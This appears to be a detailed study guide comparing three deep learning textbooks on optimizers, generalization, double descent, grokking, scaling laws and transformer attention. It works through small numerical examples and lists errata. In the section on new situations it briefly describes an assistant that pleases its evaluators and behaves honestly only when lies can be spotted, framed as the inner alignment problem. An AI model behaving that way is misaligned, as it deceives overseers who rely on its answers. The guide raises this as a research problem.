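The best warmup length still has to be found by experiment. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) reports 30 training runs of a 100-million-parameter model with Muon, a newer optimizer, and finds that the best length depends on the peak learning rate and on how long training will last. At the lowest peak rate, short warmups of different lengths gave nearly the same loss. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports using 2,000 warmup steps with an Adam variant and none with Muon for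 its 1.2-billion-parameter models. A learner can copy a warmup length from a similar run, but it may not be the best one.

### A common mistake: L2 penalties and weight decay under Adam

An *L2 penalty* and *weight decay* both keep weights small during training. An L2 penalty adds (λ/2) × w² to the loss for each weight w, which adds λ × w to its gradient. Weight decay doesn't change the loss, but multiplies each weight by a number slightly below 1 at every step. Under plain gradient descent, the two are equivalent if that number is 1 − α × λ, where α is the learning rate, so many people use the names interchangeably. They are not equivalent under Adam, so a learner who treats them as the same will get a different result from the one intended.

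A single step from (10, 1), with a learning rate of 0.05 and λ = 0.1, shows how the penalty differs from weight decay. The penalty changes the gradient from (10, 25) to (11, 25.1), while weight decay multiplies both parameters by 0.995.

| | Neither | L2 penalty | Weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (9.5, −0.25) | (9.45, −0.255) | (9.45, −0.255) |
| Adam | (9.95, 0.95) | (9.95, 0.95) | (9.90, 0.945) |

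The penalty has no effect on Adam's first step, because Adam divides the gradient, including the penalty's contribution, by its own size. On later steps the penalty affects weights unevenly. Suppose two weights are equal, but one typically has a gradient around 10 and the other around 0.1. Adam divides the penalty term by those typical sizes, so the penalty shrinks the first weight about 100 times more slowly than the second, whereas weight decay shrinks both at the same rate.

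Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no single L2 coefficient can reproduce weight decay in optimizers that rescale gradients as Adam does. They named Adam with separate weight decay *AdamW*. In their image-classification tests, AdamW cut the test error by about 15% compared with Adam and an L2 penalty, and the best decay setting depended much less on the learning rate. They also warned that popular software labelled an L2 penalty "weight decay". PyTorch's *weight_decay* setting still applies an L2 penalty by default in Adam, but applies true weight decay in AdamW.

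The algebraic difference between AdamW and Adam with an L2 penalty is better understood than the reason AdamW works better. *Rotational Equilibrium* (2023) suggests that AdamW's weight decay makes the weights in different parts of a network rotate at similar speeds, whereas with an L2 penalty the speed depends on the size of the gradients.

The textbooks give little help with AdamW or with how weight decay is now used. AdamW is newer than the Goodfellow book, Prince gives it one sentence on page 94, and the last optimizer to get a heading in the Bishops' book is Adam. All three books cover weight penalties in their chapters on regularization, as a remedy for overfitting. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (Apte, 2026) argues that preventing overfitting is no longer the main reason to use them, since large models now train on far more data points than they have weights. Weight decay mostly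 keeps training stable and lowers the final loss. Section 6.10 of the free textbook *Mathematical Introduction to Deep Learning* (2023) gives a formal definition of AdamW.

### Muon and current practice

Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced the Muon optimizer in 2024, too late for any of the three books to cover it. Apte finds that Muon is the main optimizer in the training recipes that developers of leading open models have disclosed since 2025, and lists GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. All three models were trained with a weight decay of 0.1, a peak learning rate of 0.0002 or 0.00025, and a final rate one tenth of the peak. This evidence covers only open models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish comparable detail about their leading models.

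Most of a transformer's parameters are in weight matrices, and Muon treats each matrix as a whole, whereas Adam treats every entry separately. Muon builds up a momentum matrix M from the gradients. M stretches some directions more than others, and Muon evens this out by setting the amounts of stretching, called *singular values*, all to 1.

Suppose M has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). It turns the input (1, 1) into (4, 4) and the input (1, −1) into (2, −2), so its singular values are 4 and 2. If M were the first gradient, Adam would keep only the signs, which gives a matrix of four 1s. That matrix turns (1, 1) into (2, 2) but (1, −1) into (0, 0), so Adam's step would ignore the weaker direction completely. Muon's update has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which treats the two directions equally. The full step is

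W ← (1 − η × λ) × W − η × c × O

where W is the weight matrix, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay, O the matrix with its singular values set to 1, and c a factor that depends on the size of the matrix. DeepSeek chooses c so that it can reuse learning rates it had tuned for AdamW.

Muon, one of the newest optimizers, uses repeated matrix multiplication because finding singular values exactly would be slow. In the last two of DeepSeek's ten rounds, each singular value s becomes 2s − 1.5s³ + 0.5s⁵, which takes 0.8 to 0.996 and then to 1.000. Goodfellow and colleagues explain the singular value decomposition on page 42, so their chapter is useful preparation for Muon even though it is one of the oldest in the three books.

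Intuitions from the narrow bowl only partly carry over to Muon. In the bowl, at a learning rate of exactly 0.08, b's share of the loss stopped falling and each of b's steps undid the one before. *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that language models trained with Muon still reach a point where the loss balances in this way, but the balance no longer comes with reversing steps.

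Training recipes are still changing. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports tests of Muon and its rival SOAP on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Apte proposes weakening the weight decay as the learning rate falls, and reached the same loss with about 30% fewer steps on a model of 932 million parameters. That is a large reduction, but the model is tiny compared with DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model.

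AdamW is still the first optimizer to learn after Adam. DeepSeek keeps it for the parts of the network that Muon doesn't suit, such as the normalization weights and the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. It is also a reasonable default for fine-tuning (training a finished model a little further), which is probably the kind of training a self-learner will do most. According to *MuonAll* (2025), Liu and colleagues, who helped scale Muon to a model of 16 billion parameters, found that it did only about as well as AdamW when they fine-tuned a publicly available model.

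## Studying generalization

A low training loss is useful only if the model also generalizes. Textbooks changed how they teach generalization between 2016 and 2023. Goodfellow and colleagues explain why a model can be too large for its data. Prince and the Bishops also explain this, and describe experiments in which making an oversized network even larger improved it.

### Capacity, bias and variance

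Much of Goodfellow and colleagues' chapter 5, *Machine Learning Basics*, covers the classical account of generalization. A model's *capacity* is, informally, its ability to fit a wide variety of functions. To show its effect, they fit three polynomials to points from a quadratic curve. A straight line has too little capacity to follow the bend, so it underfits. A quadratic fits well. A polynomial of degree 9 overfits. It has more coefficients than training points, so it can pass through all the points, but it has a deep valley between two of them where the true curve has none. As capacity grows, training error keeps falling, while test error typically falls and then rises in a U shape.

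The usual explanation of the U divides the error into parts. *Bias* is the gap between the truth and the model's average prediction over all the training sets it might have received. *Variance* measures how widely its predictions scatter around that average. Suppose the right output for some input is 3, and there are two equally likely training sets, A and B:

| | Prediction after A | Prediction after B | Bias squared | Variance | Average squared error |
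|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Flexible model | 1 | 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The flexible model is right on average but has the larger error. Extra capacity tends to lower bias and raise variance, so total error is smallest at an intermediate capacity. Noise in the targets adds a third component of error that no model can remove. In Prince's example of a small network trained on 15 points, the best capacity is four hidden units.

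Nobody can calculate bias and variance for a real task, because that would require the true function and many separate training sets. Researchers instead train models of several sizes and compare them on *validation data*, which they set aside for choosing between models. They keep the test data for the final evaluation. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that even test results become too optimistic when a whole field competes on the same test set for years, so benchmark scores can overstate how well models generalize.

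### Networks that fit random labels

Statistical learning theory provides upper bounds on how far test error can exceed training error. These bounds rise with the model's capacity and fall with the number of training examples. One measure of capacity is the *VC dimension*, the size of the largest set of points that a two-class classifier can label in every possible way. Goodfellow and colleagues say that researchers rarely use these bounds for deep networks, partly because the bounds are often very loose.

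Zhang and colleagues showed how serious this problem is in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained an image-recognition network called Inception on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. They kept the true labels in some runs and replaced some or all of them with random classes in others, leaving the learning rate and other settings unchanged.

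The network fitted the random labels perfectly. As the share of random labels approached 100%, test error approached 90%, the error rate from guessing among ten classes. The same network does far better when the labels are true. A limit on test error based only on the network's capacity has to allow for both outcomes, so it can't explain why the network does well on true labels. An explanation also has to account for the data and the training procedure.

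Zhang and colleagues also found that the network could fit random data with or without the standard methods for reducing overfitting. Prince discusses the experiment on page 403 and provides a notebook for trying a version of it. This is a good first experiment for a self-learner because a perfect training score on meaningless labels is memorable.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues proposed a way to reconcile the U-shaped curve with the success of very large networks in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018). Test error follows the U until the model has just enough capacity to fit the training data exactly. It peaks near that point, then falls again as the model grows. They called this pattern *double descent*.

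Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) found double descent in convolutional networks, residual networks and transformers. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) describes training ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for up to 4,000 epochs with 15% of the labels deliberately wrong. Nakkiran's team defined *effective capacity* as the largest number of examples that a model and its training procedure can fit with almost no error. Since longer training raises effective capacity, test error can also fall, rise and fall again during a single run. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, a short summary of the work, adds that the pattern appears without early stopping or other regularization (measures against overfitting).

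Prince's section 8.4 demonstrates double descent with an experiment that readers can run at home. The data set, MNIST-1D, has 40 inputs per example and ten classes. He trains networks with two hidden layers on 10,000 examples, using Adam for 4,000 steps, and tests them on another 5,000. With correct labels, test error keeps falling as the network grows. When he randomizes 15% of the training labels, test error falls, rises until the network can memorize the data, and then drops below its earlier minimum. The peak is near the size at which the network has as many parameters as training examples, about 77 hidden units per layer.

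Prince's problem 8.4 is a good test of whether readers have understood the idea. Readers have to predict what happens to a network with 200 units per layer and 50,410 parameters when the training set grows from 10,000 examples to 50,410. The extra data may increase the test error, because they move the network back towards the peak. Prince gives this reasoning in his notes on pages 134–135.

The Bishops cover double descent in about two pages, starting on page 268, directly after early stopping. They explain the bias–variance trade-off on page 123, so someone who stops after the first few chapters will learn about the trade-off but not double descent. Goodfellow and colleagues published their book too early to include double descent, but they write in chapter 7, *Regularization for Deep Learning*, that the best model in practice is almost always a large one with suitable regularization.

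### How gradient descent chooses among exact fits

A large network can fit its training data in many ways, and some of them are useless on new data. The tendency of a training procedure to end at particular solutions, even though nothing in the loss asks for them, is its *implicit bias*. (This has nothing to do with the bias in bias and variance.)

A linear model with two weights can fit a single training example in many ways. If the output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the example is x = (1, 2) with target 5, any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit it exactly, including (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) reaches (1, 2).

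The reason is in the gradient of the squared error:

gradient = 2 × (output − 5) × (1, 2)

The error changes during training, but the gradient always points along (1, 2) or directly against it, so weights that start at zero stay multiples of (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.05, each step halves the remaining error, and the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), (0.75, 1.5) and (0.875, 1.75). The only multiple of (1, 2) that fits the example is (1, 2) itself.

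The weights (1, 2) are also the smallest exact fit. Every other exact fit has the form (1, 2) + s × (2, −1), because adding (2, −1) changes the output by 2 − 2 = 0. Since (1, 2) and (2, −1) are at right angles, the sum of the squared weights is 5 + 5s², which is lowest when s = 0. The sum is 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

The solution depends on the starting weights and the optimizer. Gradient descent from (2, −1) ends at (3, 1), because the starting weights don't affect the prediction on the training example and so training doesn't remove them. Adam starting from zero ends near (1.67, 1.67), since it moves both weights equally. These solutions and the one gradient descent reaches from zero all have zero training loss. But for a new input of (1, 0), gradient descent from zero predicts 1, gradient descent from (2, −1) predicts 3, and Adam predicts about 1.67.

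Small weights don't always give a sensible function, because the result depends on what the weights multiply. Goodfellow and colleagues fitted their degree-9 polynomial with the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse, which some readers of the Bishop book thought pointless. It directly calculates the exact fit with the smallest weights, but the curve still had a deep valley.

The question is still open for deep networks. Prince suggests that the starting weights or the training algorithm may favour smooth functions. On pages 141–143 he shows that step size also has an effect. Gradient descent with learning rate α behaves roughly like continuous descent on a slightly different loss, with an added penalty of α/4 times the squared length of the gradient. This penalty steers training away from steep regions.

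Chapter 20 of Prince's book, *Why does deep learning work?*, goes through other explanations and the evidence against them. For example, many researchers have suggested that solutions in flat parts of the loss surface generalize better. Experiments that varied the batch size and learning rate support this, but rescaling a network's weights can change its measured flatness without changing its outputs. Solutions fitted to random labels are also no less flat, although they can't generalize at all. This chapter is the best reason to read Prince on generalization, and neither of the other books has one like it.

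### The peak, and when more data hurts

Implicit bias helps explain the peak in double descent. Suppose the true rule is y = x, and the only training example has x = 0.1 and a target of 0.3, of which 0.2 is noise. A model with one weight can fit this example exactly only if the weight is 3, which is three times too large. If the model has a second input, which is 1 for this example, the smallest exact fit has weights of about 0.03 and 0.30. The extra weight lets the model fit the noise without extreme weights. Prince offers a similar explanation for networks on pages 412–413, where he says that the weights are largest when there are about as many parameters as examples.

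Goodfellow and colleagues write that expected test error can never increase as the training set grows. This is true if the learner picks the best method for each amount of data, since they could always ignore the extra examples. But it is false for some fixed procedures, and *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) shows this even for a simple model.

To see the size of the effect, take a linear model with 100 weights. Its inputs are independent and follow bell curves with variance 1, the squares of the true weights add up to 1, and the noise in the targets has variance 0.25. For n training examples, the average squared error of the smallest best fit on new inputs, leaving out the noise in their own targets, is

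- 1 − n/100 + 0.25n/(99 − n), for n up to 98
- 25/(n − 101), for n from 102 upwards

| Training examples | 20 | 50 | 90 | 110 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average squared error | 0.86 | 0.76 | 2.60 | 2.78 | 0.25 |

Going from 50 examples to 90 more than triples the error. In the first formula, 1 − n/100 is the part of the true rule that the examples do not yet determine, and it shrinks steadily as n grows. The other term is the effect of noise, which grows sharply as the number of examples approaches the number of weights.

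### How much double descent matters now

People studying alignment will probably encounter double descent early. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*, a forum post published the same day as the paper by Nakkiran and colleagues, recommends that everyone become familiar with it. The post credits Belkin and colleagues with the discovery, and Prince calls it recent. But according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), double descent dates back to at least three decades before Belkin's work, and both a plain linear model and ResNet18 show it. An explanation of double descent therefore has to work outside deep learning too.

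Part of the puzzle may come from how researchers count parameters. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) challenges the earlier experiments, and lecture slides from the University of British Columbia summarize the argument. In the decision tree experiments, researchers enlarged a model until it fitted the data, and only then began combining several models. The horizontal axis therefore joined two different ways of adding parameters. In linear regression, one measure of the "effective" number of parameters falls during the second descent. The argument does not cover neural networks, so it does not affect Prince's experiment.

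Double descent also seems to matter less for language models than its fame suggests. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that it generally does not appear in studies of how language models' performance changes with size. Early stopping and other regularization may be the reason, and the amount of data probably matters too. Prince writes on page 416 that nobody had shown state-of-the-art results on complex data with far fewer parameters than training examples. That is out of date if every token counts as an example, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

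*On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019), subtitled "Textbooks Need an Update", qualifies the classical account by pointing out that test error can fall while variance is still rising. A falling test curve therefore doesn't show how bias and variance are each changing, so researchers have to measure them separately.

Theorists have recently looked for better measures of simplicity than the number of parameters. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* suggests compressibility, since larger models in the second descent can fit the data about equally well but have shorter descriptions. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) also uses compression to study double descent, while *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) studies it in models that generate images. A self-learner doesn't need to follow this work closely, because Prince's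 six pages and his notebook are enough for most alignment reading.

### Grokking

*Grokking* is a sudden improvement on test data long after a model has fitted its training data perfectly. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks trained on small algorithmic tasks. A typical task is addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2. A 12-hour clock has 144 such sums, and a researcher might train on half of them and test on the rest. The network first memorizes the training sums and gets the others wrong. After much more training on the same sums, it starts getting the others right.

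Prince covers grokking in one paragraph and a graph on pages 412–413. He reports Liu and colleagues' (2023) explanation that the network's weights start out too large. The network fits the training data but behaves erratically between the training points until regularization slowly shrinks the weights into a range where it generalizes.

The two-weight model can imitate this. If the weights start at (3, 1), which already fits the training example, and the true rule is (1, 2), plain gradient descent never changes them. Suppose we add weight decay that multiplies both weights by 0.999 at each step, with a learning rate of 0.05. Training keeps the prediction for the training example at about 4.99, but the unnecessary part of the weights, (2, −1), doesn't affect that prediction, so it slowly shrinks. For an input of (1, 0), where the right answer is 1, the prediction falls from 3 to 1.73 after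 1,000 steps and 1.01 after 5,000. Training error stays close to zero throughout. Because the toy model improves gradually, it shows why generalization can come late but not why it comes suddenly.

Alignment researchers are interested in grokking partly because the networks are small enough to analyze in detail. For example, a network can learn clock addition by treating each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 5 is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2. A researcher who finds such a mechanism inside a network can watch it form before the test score improves. If useful or dangerous abilities in larger models also develop this way, a flat test score would be poor evidence that nothing is changing.

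Neither the Goodfellow book nor the Bishop book has a section on grokking. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) has a full chapter on it, which covers clock-style arithmetic and hidden progress. The book is written for researchers and graduate students who already know basic machine learning, so it works better as a supplement to the three textbooks than as a substitute for any of them.

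### Scaling laws

*Scaling laws* are formulas fitted to experiments that predict a model's loss from its size, the amount of training data, or the computation used. A common form is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. It plays the role of what Goodfellow and colleagues call the *Bayes error*, the error that even a perfect model makes because the data are partly random.

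Suppose that E is 1.7, that a and b are both 0.3, and that a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens has a loss of 1.7 + 1 + 1 = 3.7. (These numbers are invented for easy arithmetic.) Because 10^0.3 is about 2, ten times as many parameters would halve the second term and lower the loss to 3.2. Another tenfold increase would lower it only to 2.95. Returns diminish predictably, so a developer can estimate the benefit of a large run before paying for it.

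The formula also shows how to divide a training budget between model size and data. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a model ten times larger can see only a tenth of the data on the same budget. In the example, the larger model gets 1.7 + 0.5 + 2 = 4.2, which is worse than the smaller model's 3.7. Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) did the best-known work on language models. They disagreed about the best balance, with Hoffmann and colleagues recommending smaller models and more data.

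None of the three books has a section on scaling laws, which is the largest gap in their treatment of generalization. Goodfellow and colleagues plot test error against the size of the training set, which is useful preparation. Zhao has a chapter on scaling laws that includes the extra computation a model can use when it answers a question, and warns that a scaling law can summarize results without explaining their causes. Scaling laws also predict average loss, but alignment researchers usually want to know when a particular ability will appear, which they can't predict from a smooth loss curve.

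### Which pages to read

| | Goodfellow book | Prince book | Bishop book | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, bias and variance | 107–127 | 118–127 | 9–15, 123–127 | Goodfellow |
| Random labels | no section | 403–404 | no section | Prince |
| Double descent | no section | 127–135 | 268–269 | Prince |
| Implicit bias | no section | 141–143, 410–413 | no section | Prince |
| Grokking | no section | 412–413 | no section | Zhao, chapter 19 |
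| Scaling laws | no section | no section | no section | Zhao, chapter 17 |
| Changed data | 526–531 | 135, 413–414 | 189–190 | Prince |

The August 2024 PDF of Prince's book has two arithmetic slips, neither of which affects his argument. Dividing each of the 40 MNIST-1D inputs into ten ranges gives one training example for every 10³⁶ cells, not the 10³⁵ printed in the book. The network with 400 units per layer has 180,810 parameters, not the 177,201 on page 402, which is the figure for a network with one output instead of ten.

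### Behaviour in new situations

All the test errors so far rest on the assumption that the training and test examples are independent draws from the same probability distribution. Goodfellow and colleagues state this assumption before they get to the U-shaped curve. Nobody can guarantee that it holds once a developer releases a model.

Suppose the test set for the two-weight model contains (2, 4) with target 10 and (3, 6) with target 15. The weights (1, 2), (3, 1) and (5, 0) all get a perfect score, because every test input is a multiple of the training input. But they predict 0, 5 and 10 respectively for the input (2, −1). Adding more multiples of the training input to the test set would never reveal this difference.

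Prince's notes on page 135 list three ways in which real data can differ from test data:

- **Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs. A model tested on short conversations may meet very long ones.
- **Prior shift** is a change in how common the outputs are. A detector trained where one message in two is harmful may raise too many false alarms where one in a thousand is.
- **Concept shift** is a change in the right answer for the same input, as when a company changes its rules on what an assistant may do.

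He also cites D'Amour and colleagues (2020), who trained otherwise identical models from different random seeds and found that their performance on corrupted data could vary enormously. One model's good score would therefore be weak evidence that another would do well. Deliberate attacks are even harder to handle, because an attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails.

Goodfellow and colleagues discuss transfer to new kinds of data on pages 526–531, mainly as a way to reuse what a model has learned. Zhao's more recent chapter on data that differ from the training data includes sections on detecting unfamiliar inputs and on language models. Neither can give a general guarantee, because the training data don't determine what a model does on all other inputs. Any guarantee requires a further assumption, such as a limit on how much the data can change.

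Prince and LaCroix connect this problem to alignment on page 421. Even when the loss function describes exactly what the developers want, unrepresentative training data can lead to a model that pursues something else. They call the challenge of preventing this the *inner alignment problem*. An assistant that tries to be honest and one that tries to please its evaluators may give the same answers whenever the evaluators can spot a lie. To tell them apart, a researcher has to test cases where the evaluators can't spot a lie, or look inside the model.

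## Studying attention and transformers

Researchers who study the internals of a language model first need to know what its parts compute. Almost all current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, and feedforward layers are small networks that process each token separately. Prince covers transformers in a 33-page chapter, and Bishop and Bishop's chapter 12, *Transformers* (2024), is 50 pages long. The Goodfellow book predates transformers and has only a short passage on attention.

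Prince starts with a restaurant review. The restaurant refused to serve the writer a ham sandwich because "it only cooks vegetarian food", and a network must connect "it" with "restaurant" to interpret the sentence correctly. If a vector of 1,024 numbers represents each of the review's 37 words, the network has 37,888 inputs, and a fully connected layer with as many outputs would need 1.4 billion weights. That layer would also work only for texts of exactly 37 words. The basic attention layer has about 3.1 million weights and reuses them for every word, so it can handle a text of any length.

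### Queries, keys and values

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. The Bishops compare these to a film-streaming service. The query is a viewer's list of wishes, the key is a film's description, and the value is the film itself. The streaming service returns the film whose key best matches the query, but attention returns a weighted average of all the values, with the largest weights on the best matches. The formula is

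Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the tokens' queries, keys and values, one token per row, and d is the number of entries in each query. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries.

Suppose d is 4 and the third token of a text has the query (2, 0, 0, 0). The second token's key is (ln 2, 1, 0, 3), so the dot product is 2 ln 2, and dividing by √4 gives a score of ln 2. Let the scores for the first and third tokens be 0 and ln 5. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, which gives 1, 2 and 5, then divides each by their total of 8 to give weights of 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8. If the three tokens' values are the single numbers 8, 4 and 0, the output for the third token is 1 + 1 + 0 = 2.

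Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a range where training works. If the entries of the queries and keys are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, its typical size is 8. Softmax turns scores of 8 and 0 into weights of 99.97% and 0.03%, and a small change in the scores has almost no effect on these weights. After division by √64, the scores are 1 and 0, the weights are 73% and 27%, and the same small change has almost 600 times the effect. Bishop and Bishop set the variance calculation as exercise 12.4. Prince has readers work out the derivatives when one score is 100, a more extreme case of the same problem.

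### Causal masking

Training a language model is much faster if it predicts every next token in a text in a single pass, but the input then includes the tokens it has to predict. *Causal masking* prevents each token from using later ones by setting its attention scores for them to minus infinity, which softmax turns into weights of zero.

If the second token in the example has the same query as the third, its scores are also 0, ln 2 and ln 5, but the mask removes the last one. The softmax of the remaining two scores gives weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and the output is 8/3 + 8/3 = 16/3.

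The mask also saves computation when the model generates text. Later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so the software can store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a *key-value cache* instead of recomputing them. Both books mention this saving only briefly, although Prince's problem 12.7 is to work out what the model has to compute for each new token.

### Several heads

One set of attention weights can follow only one pattern at a time, but the Bishops point out that several may matter in a text, such as one for tense and another for vocabulary. Transformers therefore run several *heads* in parallel, each with its own query, key and value matrices. The layer joins their results end to end and multiplies them by an output matrix.

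A layer of width 768 usually has 12 heads of width 64. The query matrices of all the heads together have 768 × 768 weights, and so do the key, value and output matrices, so the layer has

4 × 768² = 2,359,296 weights

plus a few thousand offsets. The total doesn't depend on the number of heads, as long as their widths add up to 768. A standard feedforward layer has a hidden layer four times as wide as its input, which takes another 8 × 768² weights.

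Each pair of attention and feedforward layers has 12 × width² weights, a formula that is useful for checking published model sizes. GPT-3 has 96 pairs of layers with a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion weights, close to the official 175 billion. Exercise 12.16 in the Bishops' book covers the same calculation for BERT, an earlier model from Google.

Attention heads may not each have a separate function. Prince cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers could remove most heads after training without much harm, and says that having several heads may mainly protect training against bad initialization.

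### Position

The attention formula ignores the order of the tokens. Without a mask, shuffling the inputs shuffles the outputs in the same way, so a network could not distinguish "the woman ate the raccoon" from "the raccoon ate the woman" (Prince's example). The transformer in "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) solves this by adding a different position vector to each token's vector.

The entries of these position vectors are sines and cosines of the position, with wavelengths from short to long. Bishop and Bishop compare them to binary numbers, in which the last digit changes at every step and the others change more slowly. Moving a fixed number of positions along the text rotates each sine–cosine pair by a fixed angle, so the network can learn to use relative positions. Later layers can largely separate position from meaning after the two vectors are added, because two random vectors with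 many entries are nearly at right angles.

GPT-3 and BERT learn their position vectors instead. The Bishops warn that such a model has no learned vector for positions beyond the length of the longest text used in training.

### Residual connections

Each attention or feedforward layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it:

x ← x + attention(x)
x ← x + feedforward(x)

These *residual connections* make deep networks much easier to train. If each layer of a 50-layer network without them passed back only a tenth of the gradient it received, 10⁻⁵⁰ of the gradient would reach the first layer. With them, each layer would pass back the whole gradient plus that tenth, so the gradient would grow by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. Such growth can make gradients too large, which is one reason transformers also need normalization.

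Prince normalizes the running total after each layer's output is added to it. The Bishops also give the *pre-norm* version, in which each layer normalizes its own copy of the total without normalizing the total itself. Most current language models use pre-norm, so readers of Prince should look up the Bishops' equations 12.21 and 12.23.

Prince also writes, on page 216, that layer normalization in a transformer uses statistics across the tokens of a sequence. But GPT-style models normalize each token separately. If they used statistics from several tokens, information from later tokens would reach earlier ones despite the mask.

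### How the three books teach it

The Goodfellow book covers attention in section 12.4.5, *Neural Machine Translation*, as an addition to recurrent networks. It describes attention as essentially a weighted average of feature vectors, with weights that the model produces. A reader will recognize this idea in a transformer, but the section doesn't cover transformer layers.

The Bishops give the best derivation of attention because they show why each matrix is needed. They begin with a version that has no parameters, in which each token's own vector serves as its query, key and value. They then add one learned matrix, but the score between two tokens is still the same in both directions. "Chisel" should point strongly to "tool", while "tool" should point only weakly to "chisel", since there are many other tools. The Bishops solve this problem by using separate query and key matrices.

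Prince states the full attention mechanism almost at once and relies on pictures to explain it. His figure 12.1 shows three outputs, each mixing the same three values in different proportions, and figure 12.4 shows the matrix version. Both are useful to have open while reading code. He also provides four notebooks, on self-attention, multi-head attention, tokenization and ways of choosing the next token.

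Both books cover the three main types of transformer. Decoders such as GPT-3 predict the next token, encoders such as BERT fill in missing ones, and encoder–decoders translate one sequence into another. Prince is better on splitting text into tokens and on long texts, where doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of attention scores. His research notes are also longer, and in them he warns that many proposed improvements to transformers make no meaningful difference in controlled tests.

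The Bishops cover more of what people do with a trained model. They explain *temperature*, a setting that divides the scores before the final softmax. If three possible next tokens have probabilities of 1/8, 2/8 and 5/8, a temperature of 0.5 squares the numerators and changes the probabilities to 1/30, 4/30 and 25/30. They also explain LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes a weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a 768 × 768 matrix and an inner width of 8, this means training 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824.

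The Bishops have 16 exercises to Prince's ten, but at least three of theirs need correcting:

- **Exercise 12.3** asks for a proof that the parameter-free version leaves the inputs unchanged if they are all at right angles. This is only approximately true, and only for long vectors. The tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) give weights of 0.73 and 0.27, so the first output is (0.73, 0.27).
- **Exercise 12.5** asks readers to rewrite several heads as a sum. The matrices in the printed answer have incompatible shapes, and H should stand for the softmax weights alone.
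- **Exercise 12.15** is about why choosing the likeliest token at each step can miss the likeliest sequence, but its table of probabilities adds up to 0.75. It works with probabilities of 0.3 for AA, 0.3 for AB, 0 for BA and 0.4 for BB. The first choice is then A, although BB is the likeliest pair.

The table lists the pages on each topic.

| | Goodfellow book | Prince book | Bishop book | Best explanation |
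|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention as a weighted average | section 12.4.5 | 208–213 | 358–366 | Bishop |
| Scaling and several heads | no section | 214–215 | 366–368 | Bishop |
| Position | no section | 213–214, 236 | 371–374 | Bishop |
| Residual connections and the full layer | no section | 189–192, 215–216 | 274–276, 368–370 | Bishop |
| Tokens | no section | 216–218 | 377–378 | Prince |
| Masking and GPT models | no section | 222–225 | 383–386 | Prince |
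| Long texts | no section | 227–228, 236–237 | 371 | Prince |
| LoRA | no section | no section | 392–393 | Bishop |

### Rows, columns and errors that raise no alarm

Prince puts each token's vector in a column, and Bishop and Bishop put it in a row. The calculation is the same, but the formulas look different:

| | Prince | Bishop |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the data | width × tokens | tokens × width |
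| Queries | Ω X | X W |
| Query matrix for one head | 64 × 768 | 768 × 64 |
| Attention | V · softmax(KᵀQ / √d) | softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V |
| Softmax works along | each column | each row |
| The mask removes scores | below the diagonal | above the diagonal |

Prince also makes one mistake, on page 219, where he gives the shape of BERT's matrices as 1024 × 64. His own formula requires 64 × 1024.

PyTorch code normally has tokens in rows, as in the Bishop book, but PyTorch's standard linear layer stores the weight matrix in Prince's shape and transposes it before use. A reader who copies either book's formula into code can therefore easily get a matrix the wrong way round. If the matrix isn't square, the program stops with an error. Many matrices in a transformer are square, though, and then the program runs and gives wrong answers. For example, if W has rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), multiplying it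 by the vector (1, 0) gives (1, 0) with the vector as a column on the right, but (1, 2) with the vector as a row on the left.

Applying softmax in the wrong direction is just as easy, because the table of scores has as many rows as columns. In the worked example, suppose all three tokens have the same query, so that every row of scores is 0, ln 2 and ln 5 before masking. The code has the data in rows, but a reader of Prince applies softmax to the columns:

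| Token | Correct weights | Output | Weights with softmax down the columns | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 8 | 1/3, 0, 0 | 8/3 |
| 2 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 16/3 | 1/3, 1/2, 0 | 14/3 |
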